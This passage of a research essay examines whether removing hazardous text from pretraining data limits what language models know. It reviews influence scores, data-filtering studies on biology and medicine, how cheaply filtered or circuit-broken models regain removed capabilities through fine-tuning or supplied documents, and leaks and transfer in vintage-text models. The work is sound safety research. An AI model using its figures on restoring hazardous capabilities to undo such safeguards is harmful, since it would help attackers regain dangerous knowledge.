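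MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million parameters, it scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on four stretches of 100 steps. On the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, but the batch size varied along with the length, so their effects are hard to separate.

Even the accurate rankings applied only to the training run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the original. So a document that caused an answer in one model may not have caused it in another model trained on the same corpus.

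Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently made up more than twice as large a share of the most influential blocks as of the corpus, among both the most helpful blocks and the most harmful. Lee and colleagues then continued training from the point where the skill had begun to appear, leaving out one type of data at a time.

| Data left out | Average number correct out of 200 |
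|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Procedures described in words | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Simple arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The influence scores ranked the four types of data correctly. They did not show that leaving out worked examples would keep the model from learning the skill at all, while leaving out simple facts would reduce its correct answers by only 22. The worked examples were also in the same format as the test, so part of the loss may have come from not learning the format rather than the arithmetic.

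### Why influence scores don't give upper bounds

An upper bound on a model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry has to cover every question that someone might ask, but an influence score covers only one question or a chosen set. Computing the score also requires a trained model, so a developer can't use it to predict, before training, what a model will know, except by extrapolating from another model. And if the model can't yet answer the question, there may be little to trace. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that accuracy close to chance limits what attribution can show.

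*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measures influence without choosing a question, by calculating how far each example moved a model's weights towards their final values. In the Pythia models, text related to literature moved the weights in this direction more strongly early in training, and text on science and technology did so later. This measure is informative about training as a whole, but even when a document moves the weights a long way, it may not be clear what the model can now do.

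Influence functions are also local, meaning they describe the effect of a very small change in the data. Removing all the text on a subject is a large change, and the effects of many documents don't simply add up.

Suppose a model has a single weight and ten training documents. Nine of them state that some quantity is 1, and the tenth states that it is 0. If the model minimises the squared error, it learns the average, which is 0.9. The influence function predicts that removing one of the nine would lower this by 0.01, which is close to the true figure of 0.011. The effect is small because the other eight documents still state the same thing. Adding up the predictions for all nine gives a fall of 0.09, to 0.81, but if the developer removed all nine and retrained the model, it would learn 0.

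*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when both change the query loss in similar ways. In six tests on small models, none of which were language models, the method matched the results of retraining much better than simple addition did.

The extra term would barely help in the ten-document example, because it still relies on the original estimate of how far the weight moves. If the query loss is half the squared distance from 1, removing the nine documents raises it by 0.495. Simple addition predicts a rise of 0.009, and the extra term increases that prediction to only 0.013. An auditor should therefore trust these sums least for widely repeated knowledge.

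### The case for attribution

Defenders of attribution can reply that ranking documents is often enough. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues found that the predicted effects of removing groups of examples correlated strongly with the actual effects on a range of real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were badly wrong. They also showed that this correlation is not guaranteed, so the reply depends on how closely a pretraining corpus resembles the much smaller datasets they studied.

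Attribution can also find text that a word search would miss. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared methods for finding 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a random order would score about 0.007, the keyword search BM25 scored 0.292 and the gradient method LESS scored 0.659. The paper's own method, a small model trained to imitate gradient rankings, scored 0.646 in a fraction of the time, but it performs much worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. An auditor could start from a few known hazardous documents and use attribution to look for others with similar effects on the model.

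A method that works on a small pool of candidates may not work on a whole corpus, though. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on 300 candidate sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 on a measure of how high the first correct sentence ranks. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

Matlin and colleagues make the most ambitious case, that developers should use attribution to decide what to train on. They accept that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run it came from, but they want to use it to find an explanation, such as "worked examples help with multi-step arithmetic", that developers can test on new data and then apply without computing more gradients.

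Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to look for the training documents that made a small model produce toxic language. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced the model's toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. They then found that the document scores mixed up toxic passages with common words and stray tokens in harmless text. When they penalised only the relevant tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

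Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say their position would be wrong if rules derived from attribution did no better on new data than less compute-intensive ways of selecting text, given the same total compute. They also insist that developers test any proposed change to the data by training on it. An auditor who suspects that a model's skill in chemistry depends on a certain kind of document would likewise have to remove those documents and train again.

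## What happens when text is removed before training

Removing documents and training again is the most direct test of the absence argument. Researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on the full corpus and one on a filtered copy, and give both the same test. If the removed text was the only way to learn the subject, the model trained on the filtered copy should do no better than guessing. If it does better, at least one of the argument's premises is false, or models can score above chance on the test without knowing the subject.

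Each comparison takes at least two full training runs, so researchers mostly use small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous subjects. One of the largest public studies is *Deep Ignorance*, for which O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep models from learning the biology that WMDP asks about. They started with 24,453 scientific papers on the relevant subjects, which the benchmark's creators had collected. A language model extracted technical terms from part of this set, and the researchers kept only terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology. That left 6,178 terms. The full filter has two stages:

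1. **Blocklist.** Software searches every document for the terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and scores how likely each is to cover the unwanted subjects. The filter removes any document that scores above about 1 percent, a deliberately cautious threshold.

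The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 percent. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models had fewer documents, so they trained on some of them twice.

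In tests, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch. Its recall may have been lower on the actual corpus, because the test documents were mostly scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. A relevant web page that the blocklist missed could not have been in the test. Precision was only 44 to 58 percent, so around half the flagged test documents were harmless.

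### Scores with and without the text

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all four options shown (868 questions) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

General performance hardly changed, even though the strong filter removed about one document in twelve. Biology scores fell a lot, but they reached the chance level of 25 percent only when the software scored each answer separately. When the prompt listed all four options, the models still scored about ten points above chance, although O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

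The filtered models might have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

A model that scores at chance may still know some of the answers. With 1,076 questions, a measured score of 24.4 percent is compatible with a true score of up to about 27 percent. After correcting for guessing, a model with that true score knows almost 3 percent of the answers, or about 29.

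### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model that scores at chance on a test may still have the knowledge being tested, because the test may fail to elicit it. Even if the knowledge is completely absent, that doesn't mean it would be hard to restore, since the model could be taught it in an hour.

Training a model further on unrelated text can help show whether knowledge is missing or only hidden. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia text. For comparison, they did the same with models that had trained on the full corpus and then undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The circuit-broken models soon began answering the biology questions again, which shows that they still had the knowledge. The filtered models did not improve, which is good evidence that they had never learned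 most of it.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This is a demanding test because WMDP includes questions written from these papers. All the models improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking alone failed after a small fraction of this training.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very much. Someone who can run a hundred steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. The researchers think finding good training data would be harder, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That difficulty protects a model less in subjects where the data is free to download.

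### Supplying the text at the time of use

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how much the absence argument depends on its closed-book premise. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt.

Without the abstract, the filtered models scored close to chance. With it, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

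The test was easy in two ways. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, and they always supplied the right abstract, whereas a real search also returns irrelevant or misleading pages. The result doesn't show that a filtered model with reference material could do an expert's work. Even so, it shows that an auditor can't assume a conclusion about a closed-book model still holds when the model has a search tool, and many people now use models with search tools.

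Circuit breaking did better here, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. But none of the defences worked when the researchers first trained the models on the biology papers and then supplied the abstracts.

The open-book result could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and let only approved scientists connect it to a database of the removed material.

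### Anthropic's study and the surviving margin

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers and chose a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful documents. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered datasets of the same size.

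Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop of 2.9 points. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they measure it against chance:

- The unfiltered model's margin above chance was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points.
- The filtered model's margin was 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points.
- The filter therefore removed 2.9/8.7, or about 33 percent, of the margin.

Measuring from 25 percent makes sense because filtering can't be expected to push a model below guessing. But the margins above 25 percent are small, so the percentage reduction is imprecise. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points on each score. If those errors are independent, the reduction is 33 percent, give or take about 6 percentage points.

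The percentage also depends heavily on the question format. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 percent of the margin when all four options were shown, and the whole margin when each answer was scored separately. Both results compare the same two models on questions from the same benchmark.

In Anthropic's experiment, two-thirds of the margin over chance remained after filtering. An auditor who knew only that the developer had filtered out the text, and who trusted the absence argument, would have wrongly predicted a score of 25 percent. There are at least three possible reasons. The classifier may have missed relevant documents, the model may have worked out some answers from permitted text, or it may have guessed well from the wording of the options. Only the first two would mean that the model has hazardous knowledge, and we can't tell from the scores alone which reasons apply.

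The auditor could still say that the model scores no more than about 31 percent on this test with this kind of prompting. But that bound comes from the test, so better elicitation might raise the score above it. The bound also doesn't show which answers the model still knows. After the usual correction for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 12 to 8 percent, and the remaining 8 percent could include the most dangerous ones.

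Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. They left to later work the question of how much of the lost ability would return with further training or with text in the prompt.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document-level filter must either remove a farming article because of one paragraph on disease or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford avoid this by filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small to show much dangerous capability, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

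A classifier labels each token in the corpus as medical or not, using the words on both sides because "virus", for example, means different things in medicine and computing. The researchers then tried two methods. The milder one lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The stricter one also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

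Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered text and measured how well each predicted medical text. To match the largest model trained with the stricter filtering method, an unfiltered model would need 7,000 times less computation than that model used. To match the largest model trained with document filtering, it would need about 30 times less.

These "compute slowdowns" are easier to picture as model sizes. The researchers increased training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 20 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has roughly 330 million parameters. I would treat the 7,000 figure as a rough estimate,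 because 20 million parameters is well below the smallest model in the study and the figure is therefore probably an extrapolation.

Document filtering and token filtering both brought the largest models close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. But when the models had to answer health questions in their own words, the one trained with document filtering gave better answers than the ones trained with token filtering, so models that score near chance on an exam can still differ in medical knowledge.

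Token filtering reduced the share of correct free answers by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures). Some answers were nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Free answers are useful evidence because a model can't get them right by picking the longest option. The filtered models still retained something about the subject, since a simple classifier could use their internal activity to tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could with the unfiltered model.

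### How much it costs to restore a capability

Researchers train a filtered model on the missing material until it does as well as the unfiltered one, and measure how much training that takes. This is more informative than a score alone because it shows how much training an attacker would need, but the results vary greatly.

| Study | Largest filtered model | Material removed | Measure of recovery | Training needed |
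|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to WMDP | Answering WMDP questions | More than 300 million tokens |
| *DETER* | 1 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million tokens |
| Protein models | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

The lowest figure is from *DETER*, in which Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus. A billion-parameter model trained on the rest then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the whole corpus.

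Much of the difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from how the capability was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning many facts. The target was also fairly low, because the unfiltered model had trained on web pages, with no extra training on medical papers. If a developer reports that a capability is "3,000 times harder to restore" than in another study, the reason may only be that the developer chose a harder test.

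Glarou and Jaggi also added a second safeguard to filtering. After every 50 training steps, they took one step that made some of the removed documents less probable. This raised the number of tokens needed for recovery twentyfold, to 2.09 million, with little loss of general performance. They describe even this number as small in absolute terms, because it is 0.01 percent of the tokens used in pretraining.

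*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how much money it takes to undo filtering. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins and recorded how much computation they needed to catch up with the unfiltered ones.

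| Model size | Computation to recover prediction of viral proteins |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million parameters | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The top of the last range equals about 20 hours of computing on one high-end processor, or $79 at $4 an hour. Recovering the ability to predict the effects of mutations, a more practical task, took less computing, at 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs for the largest model.

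These prices leave out the cost of finding the data. Maiwald and colleagues think this is reasonable for proteins, since most of the sequences are public. They also estimate that someone who already had the papers could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for about $50 in computation. But that covers only the 10,000 steps of training, after which the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Full recovery would cost more, though probably not enough to stop a determined group.

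Results differ on whether larger models are harder to restore. Larger protein models took more computation and more tokens to restore. In *DETER*, filtered models needed about the same number of tokens at every size from 113 million to 1 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training. Some of this difference may arise because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger text models trained on more. It would be unwise to conclude from the protein models alone that restoring a frontier model will take a lot of computation.

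### Whether the results apply to larger models

The largest model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, about a fortieth as many as Beam. But the effect of filtering grew with scale in each study that measured this. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the gap between them widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others. The token-level models and the protein models showed the same pattern.

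The filtered protein models still improved as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 at predicting the effects of viral mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and the filtered models improved by 0.071. For setting an upper bound on ability, a filtered model's own score matters more than its distance from an unfiltered model, because that score can keep rising even as the gap widens.

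Larger models may also make better use of whatever a filter misses. If a filter misses 2 percent of relevant documents, a corpus 40 times larger with the same mix of text contains about 40 times as many missed documents. The token-level study warns that the trend could eventually reverse, as more capable models learn from a few examples that slip through or that someone puts in the prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, similarly predicts that aggressive filtering may work for a while but won't hold up as models improve. None of the experiments so far has shown such a reversal.

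### Imperfect classifiers

O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers can fix their filter's errors. They may be right, but it is hard to know in advance how well a classifier will work. In Anthropic's tests on artificial documents, the best classifier was a large model that followed written instructions. But when Chen and colleagues added it to their filter as a second step, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real training data.

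The token-level study tested the effect of labeling errors more systematically by deliberately switching some labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. One remedy, removing everything that looks remotely medical, worked for models with up to 521 million parameters but made them worse at other subjects. Roland and colleagues found that when only some of the unwanted documents had labels, filtering removed much less of the capability than their method, which confines each subject to a separate part of the network that the developer can switch off.

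An outside auditor needs to know more than that a developer filtered its data. Casper and colleagues note that the results of filtering seem sensitive to how developers do it, and that developers' reports often omit how much data they removed. O'Brien and colleagues make the same complaint about companies that say they filter for safety, including OpenAI in its gpt-oss documentation.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

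Most of the evidence on hazardous subjects comes from WMDP, but a result in *Deep Ignorance* casts some doubt on the scores. O'Brien and colleagues added biology documents containing deliberately false information, expecting this to further weaken the models' knowledge of the subject. Instead, the models' scores often rose. Since false information can't teach true facts, the researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

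Their checks on guessing and on familiarity with the format partly address this problem, and the free-form answers in the token-level study address more of it. But both studies mainly measure what a model can state, and a model that can't recall a fact might still be able to plan an experiment that would reveal it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text related to medical knowledge, whereas the ideal filter would remove any text that improves the capability. Some of that text may not mention medicine.

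### What the remaining text still teaches

Even a perfect filter leaves the model with everything it can work out from permitted text, including hints scattered across many documents. Roland and colleagues trained small models on two million artificial children's stories and removed four of the 48 topics. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines and time limits still predicted them as well as the unfiltered model had after 65 percent of its training. It had learned most of what it needed from the other stories, because they share the same vocabulary, grammar and plots.

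Viral proteins were harder to predict from the remaining data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly on those families, which suggests that data on one family was a poor substitute for data on another.

Researchers further trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model, which had never seen a viral protein, on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. This closed 63 percent of the gap between it and the unfiltered model at predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. That lead does little to support an upper bound on what the filtered model can do, because the filtered model regained most of the missing ability from data that the filter would have allowed.

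## Transfer: abilities the corpus does not mention

The filtered protein model recovered after training on non-viral proteins. This is an example of transfer, in which a model uses what it learned from one kind of data on a task that the data does not cover. Transfer is one way the absence argument's no-derivation premise can fail, even if the search missed nothing.

Suppose a search of the training corpus finds nothing about converting European shoe sizes to Japanese ones, but the model converts them correctly. This may be transfer, or it may be one of two other things that are easily confused with transfer.

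| Explanation | What happened | What the auditor could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Missed text | A scanned catalogue contained the conversion table, but scanning errors hid it from the search | The catalogue, with a better search |
| Composition | One page converts European sizes to American ones, another converts American sizes to Japanese ones, and the model combined them | Both pages, though neither states the answer |
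| Transfer | The model learned to read conversion charts from pages about weights and currencies, and the user's prompt included a shoe chart | Nothing about shoes |

A corpus that could not have contained the relevant text helps to tell these apart. Writing from before 1931 comes close, since nobody then could have described the programming language Python, which came out in 1991.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

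Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, April 2026). The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose 1931 as the cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a web corpus, with the same architecture and amount of computation, so that differences between the two models should come from the data.

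Researchers tested for transfer by giving several pairs of vintage and modern models HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a model counted as solving a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose web data includes code, but they solved some problems and improved slowly with scale.

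All the correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

The prompt supplied the Python keywords, the layout and nearly all of that program. From old text, the model learned to continue a pattern and perhaps that subtraction undoes addition, which any old arithmetic book would teach. Levine and colleagues think the solution suggests an understanding of inverse functions. One success in 100 attempts is weak evidence for this, because a model that made the right change only 1 percent of the time would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

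The result also doesn't clearly refute the absence argument, which assumes closed-book use, because the prompt contained the language that the corpus lacked, though not the answers. The vintage models show that a few examples can be enough for a model to do simple tasks on a subject its corpus never mentions.

With more examples, the model can do much more. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm describes fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 records of an AI agent fixing software. The resulting model solved an average of 4.48 percent of 446 real software problems. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the modern twin solved 5.75 percent after the same fine-tuning. The difference is only about six problems, and two of the twin's three runs solved 23 problems, a number talkie also reached in two of its five runs.

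Here the model learned to program in post-training, so its Python ability isn't transfer from the old text, and an audit of the pretraining data alone would not satisfy the completeness premise. The old text probably helped by teaching the model English and some reasoning, but it is hard to say how much without a third model that had no pretraining.

On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin in language understanding and numeracy but worse in knowledge. Removing questions that were anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the gap between the models. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from the mix of subjects and from badly scanned text. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. A vintage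 model's low score can therefore reflect the choice of test questions and the makeup and quality of its training text, as well as how poorly its knowledge transfers.

### Leaks of later text

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but they admit that their own models are contaminated. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

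Later text can get into the corpus when a document has the wrong date or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic n-grams, but it missed some later text. The developers of talkie's chat version also introduced modern influence by using Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. A test for transfer should therefore use the base model, which has had no post-training.

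Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, looked for leaks more systematically. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, repeated about 2.6 times. They gave it and several other models descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and measured how improbable each model found the text:

bits per byte = −log₂ *P*(text) / length of the text in bytes

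TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones, an increase of 30 percent. For talkie, the increase after 1930 was 41 percent. Llama 3.1, which was trained on modern data, assigned about the same probability to events from the whole period. These results are good evidence that most of the training text for TypewriterLM and talkie predates their cutoffs, but an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few leaks of later text.

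Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. To pass the stricter version of this test, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The best version of TypewriterLM passed for 6.2 percent of events before the cutoff and for one of the 1,168 events after it (0.1 percent).

This test can also miss leaks. The model failed on nearly 94 percent of the events from its own period, so it would probably fail on most leaked events too. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate as events from its own period, one success would suggest about 16 leaked events (1/0.062). This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single success, but it shows that a model can score close to zero on a leak test even when its corpus contains more than one leak.

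Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their probable sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which appears in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The library catalogue dated each series by the year it began (1882 and 1789), so volumes from long after 1913 passed the date filter.

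Old Chinese texts are harder still, because the open collections list no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model only on Chinese books written before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 except scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next one, which began after 1840.

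Liu then had a language model date the books from their titles, catalogue categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs containing telltale names and dates. Nearly all of these were gone afterwards, but Liu points out that this only proves the deletion rules ran. A search for markers that the rules did not use found at least four books that may be from after 1840, 14 dates from the 1840s, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

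The final Lüshi-1840 model has 983 million parameters and trained on 12,262 books. To test its cutoff, Liu measured how many bits per character it and a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, needed to encode court annals that historians compiled after 1914. Lüshi-1840 needed 0.958 times as many bits as Qwen for events up to 1820 and 1.326 times as many for events after 1840, so the ratio rose by a factor of 1.38. For four modern models without a cutoff, the same factor was between 0.99 and 1.01.

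The rise began in the 1820s instead of at 1840, because most of the recent material in the corpus was court chronicles that stop in 1820. Liu confirmed this by adding later court records to the training data of a smaller model, which lowered its factor from 1.33 to 1.16. The test therefore measures how well the corpus covers each decade's sources. It did not reveal any of the late material that the text search had found, and Liu concludes that none of the tests on the model would have revealed it.

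These cases suggest that auditors who claim a subject is absent should check the corpus with search terms that the filter did not use, and should not treat the model's ignorance as proof that the corpus is clean. Leaks could also affect the Python result. If text from the 1960s can get into a corpus that supposedly ends in 1913, a misdated computing journal could get into one that ends in 1930. The vintage models' poor performance makes it unlikely that they trained on much code, but searching their corpus for programming terms would be a better check.

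### Translation that looked like transfer

Models thought to be trained only on English can perform surprisingly well in other languages, partly because their training data contains text in those languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked six supposedly English corpora with language-detection software and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. This text made up less than 1 percent of the data, which is within the error rate of good language detectors, so ordinary filtering would not have removed it.

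A year later, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) did the same for translation. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translations in its data. The researchers looked for passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages, then searched these for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Only 0.34 percent of passages contained such a pair, but there were more than 30 million pairs in total.

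They then trained smaller versions of PaLM, replacing one type of text after another with the remaining types. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | BLEU, 1 billion parameters | BLEU, 8 billion parameters |
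|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No passages with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual passages at all | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

For the smaller model, the translations accounted for more than half the score, although they made up only 0.5 percent of the training examples. The larger model lost much less without them. Even with English-only data it scored 17.3, though its ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues think it may have transferred what it knew about English words to similar French or Spanish ones, or learned from foreign text that the language detector missed.

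Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, separated the effect of translations from that of foreign text. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. For one set of models, they removed every document that contained both languages, about 2 percent of the corpus, and average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with parallel translations, about 0.3 percent of the corpus, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the documents that mix languages without translating, which were much more numerous, raised it to just 12.4.

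Part of the drop came from models answering in the wrong language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained with bilingual documents wrote German 87 percent of the time. The model trained without them did so only 44 percent of the time and otherwise mostly copied the English. When it did write German, its translations were also worse, often losing details such as "immediately".

Scores on tests of understanding and reasoning barely changed, and Shao and colleagues conclude that these abilities carry over between languages without bilingual text. Their evidence is mixed. The models had trained on 60 billion tokens of German, so they could have learned to answer German questions from German text alone. Some scores were also near chance, such as about 52 percent on a German test with two possible answers, so they had little room to fall.

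Better evidence comes from tests that need both languages. On two tests with the question in one language and the passage in another, accuracy fell from 30.4 to 27.5 percent on one and rose from 21.7 to 23.2 percent on the other. The researchers also used the models' internal activity to match sentences with their translations. At a middle layer, this worked for 92.5 percent of sentences in models trained without bilingual documents and 93.7 percent in models trained with them. For single words, the figures were 55.1 and 68.7 percent. So models seem to learn roughly which sentences correspond without seeing translations, but they need translations to match individual words well.

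*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this more strictly by using separate models for each language. An audit of the training data for the main experiments found at most 0.1 percent English in the non-English corpora. Even so, models of different languages represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, translated pairs averaged 0.78 and randomly matched sentences averaged 0.17.

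Zhou and colleagues found that a rotation was enough to convert an English model's internal activity into a German model's. When they rotated the English model's activity on a question about a capital city and inserted it into the German model, the German model usually gave the English model's answer. This probably works because people write about the same world in every language. But the researchers needed translated sentences to work out the rotation, so neither model could have translated by itself.

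A model can also appear to show transfer when its corpus contained the answers in another language. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and then tested the models in English. All four improved, with Mistral rising from 57.7 to 69.0 percent and Qwen from 55.3 to 58.1. Two methods of detecting contamination from the models' English outputs mostly failed to detect it. Some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, because the comparison models did not train on an equal number of unrelated Arabic questions. An auditor who searched the corpus only for English text would have attributed the whole gain to transfer.

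### What a topic search can miss

A topic search finds documents by what they are about, so it can miss documents that teach an ability through their form. A holiday listing in French and English is about a flat, but it also teaches translation. Shao and colleagues found that academic sites, such as thesis collections, made up about 35 percent of the main sources of parallel text they identified, and dictionaries and travel sites about 15 percent each. A search for documents about translation would probably find only the dictionaries. Researchers found the rest by searching for documents in two languages, but they knew to do this because they had already seen models translate.

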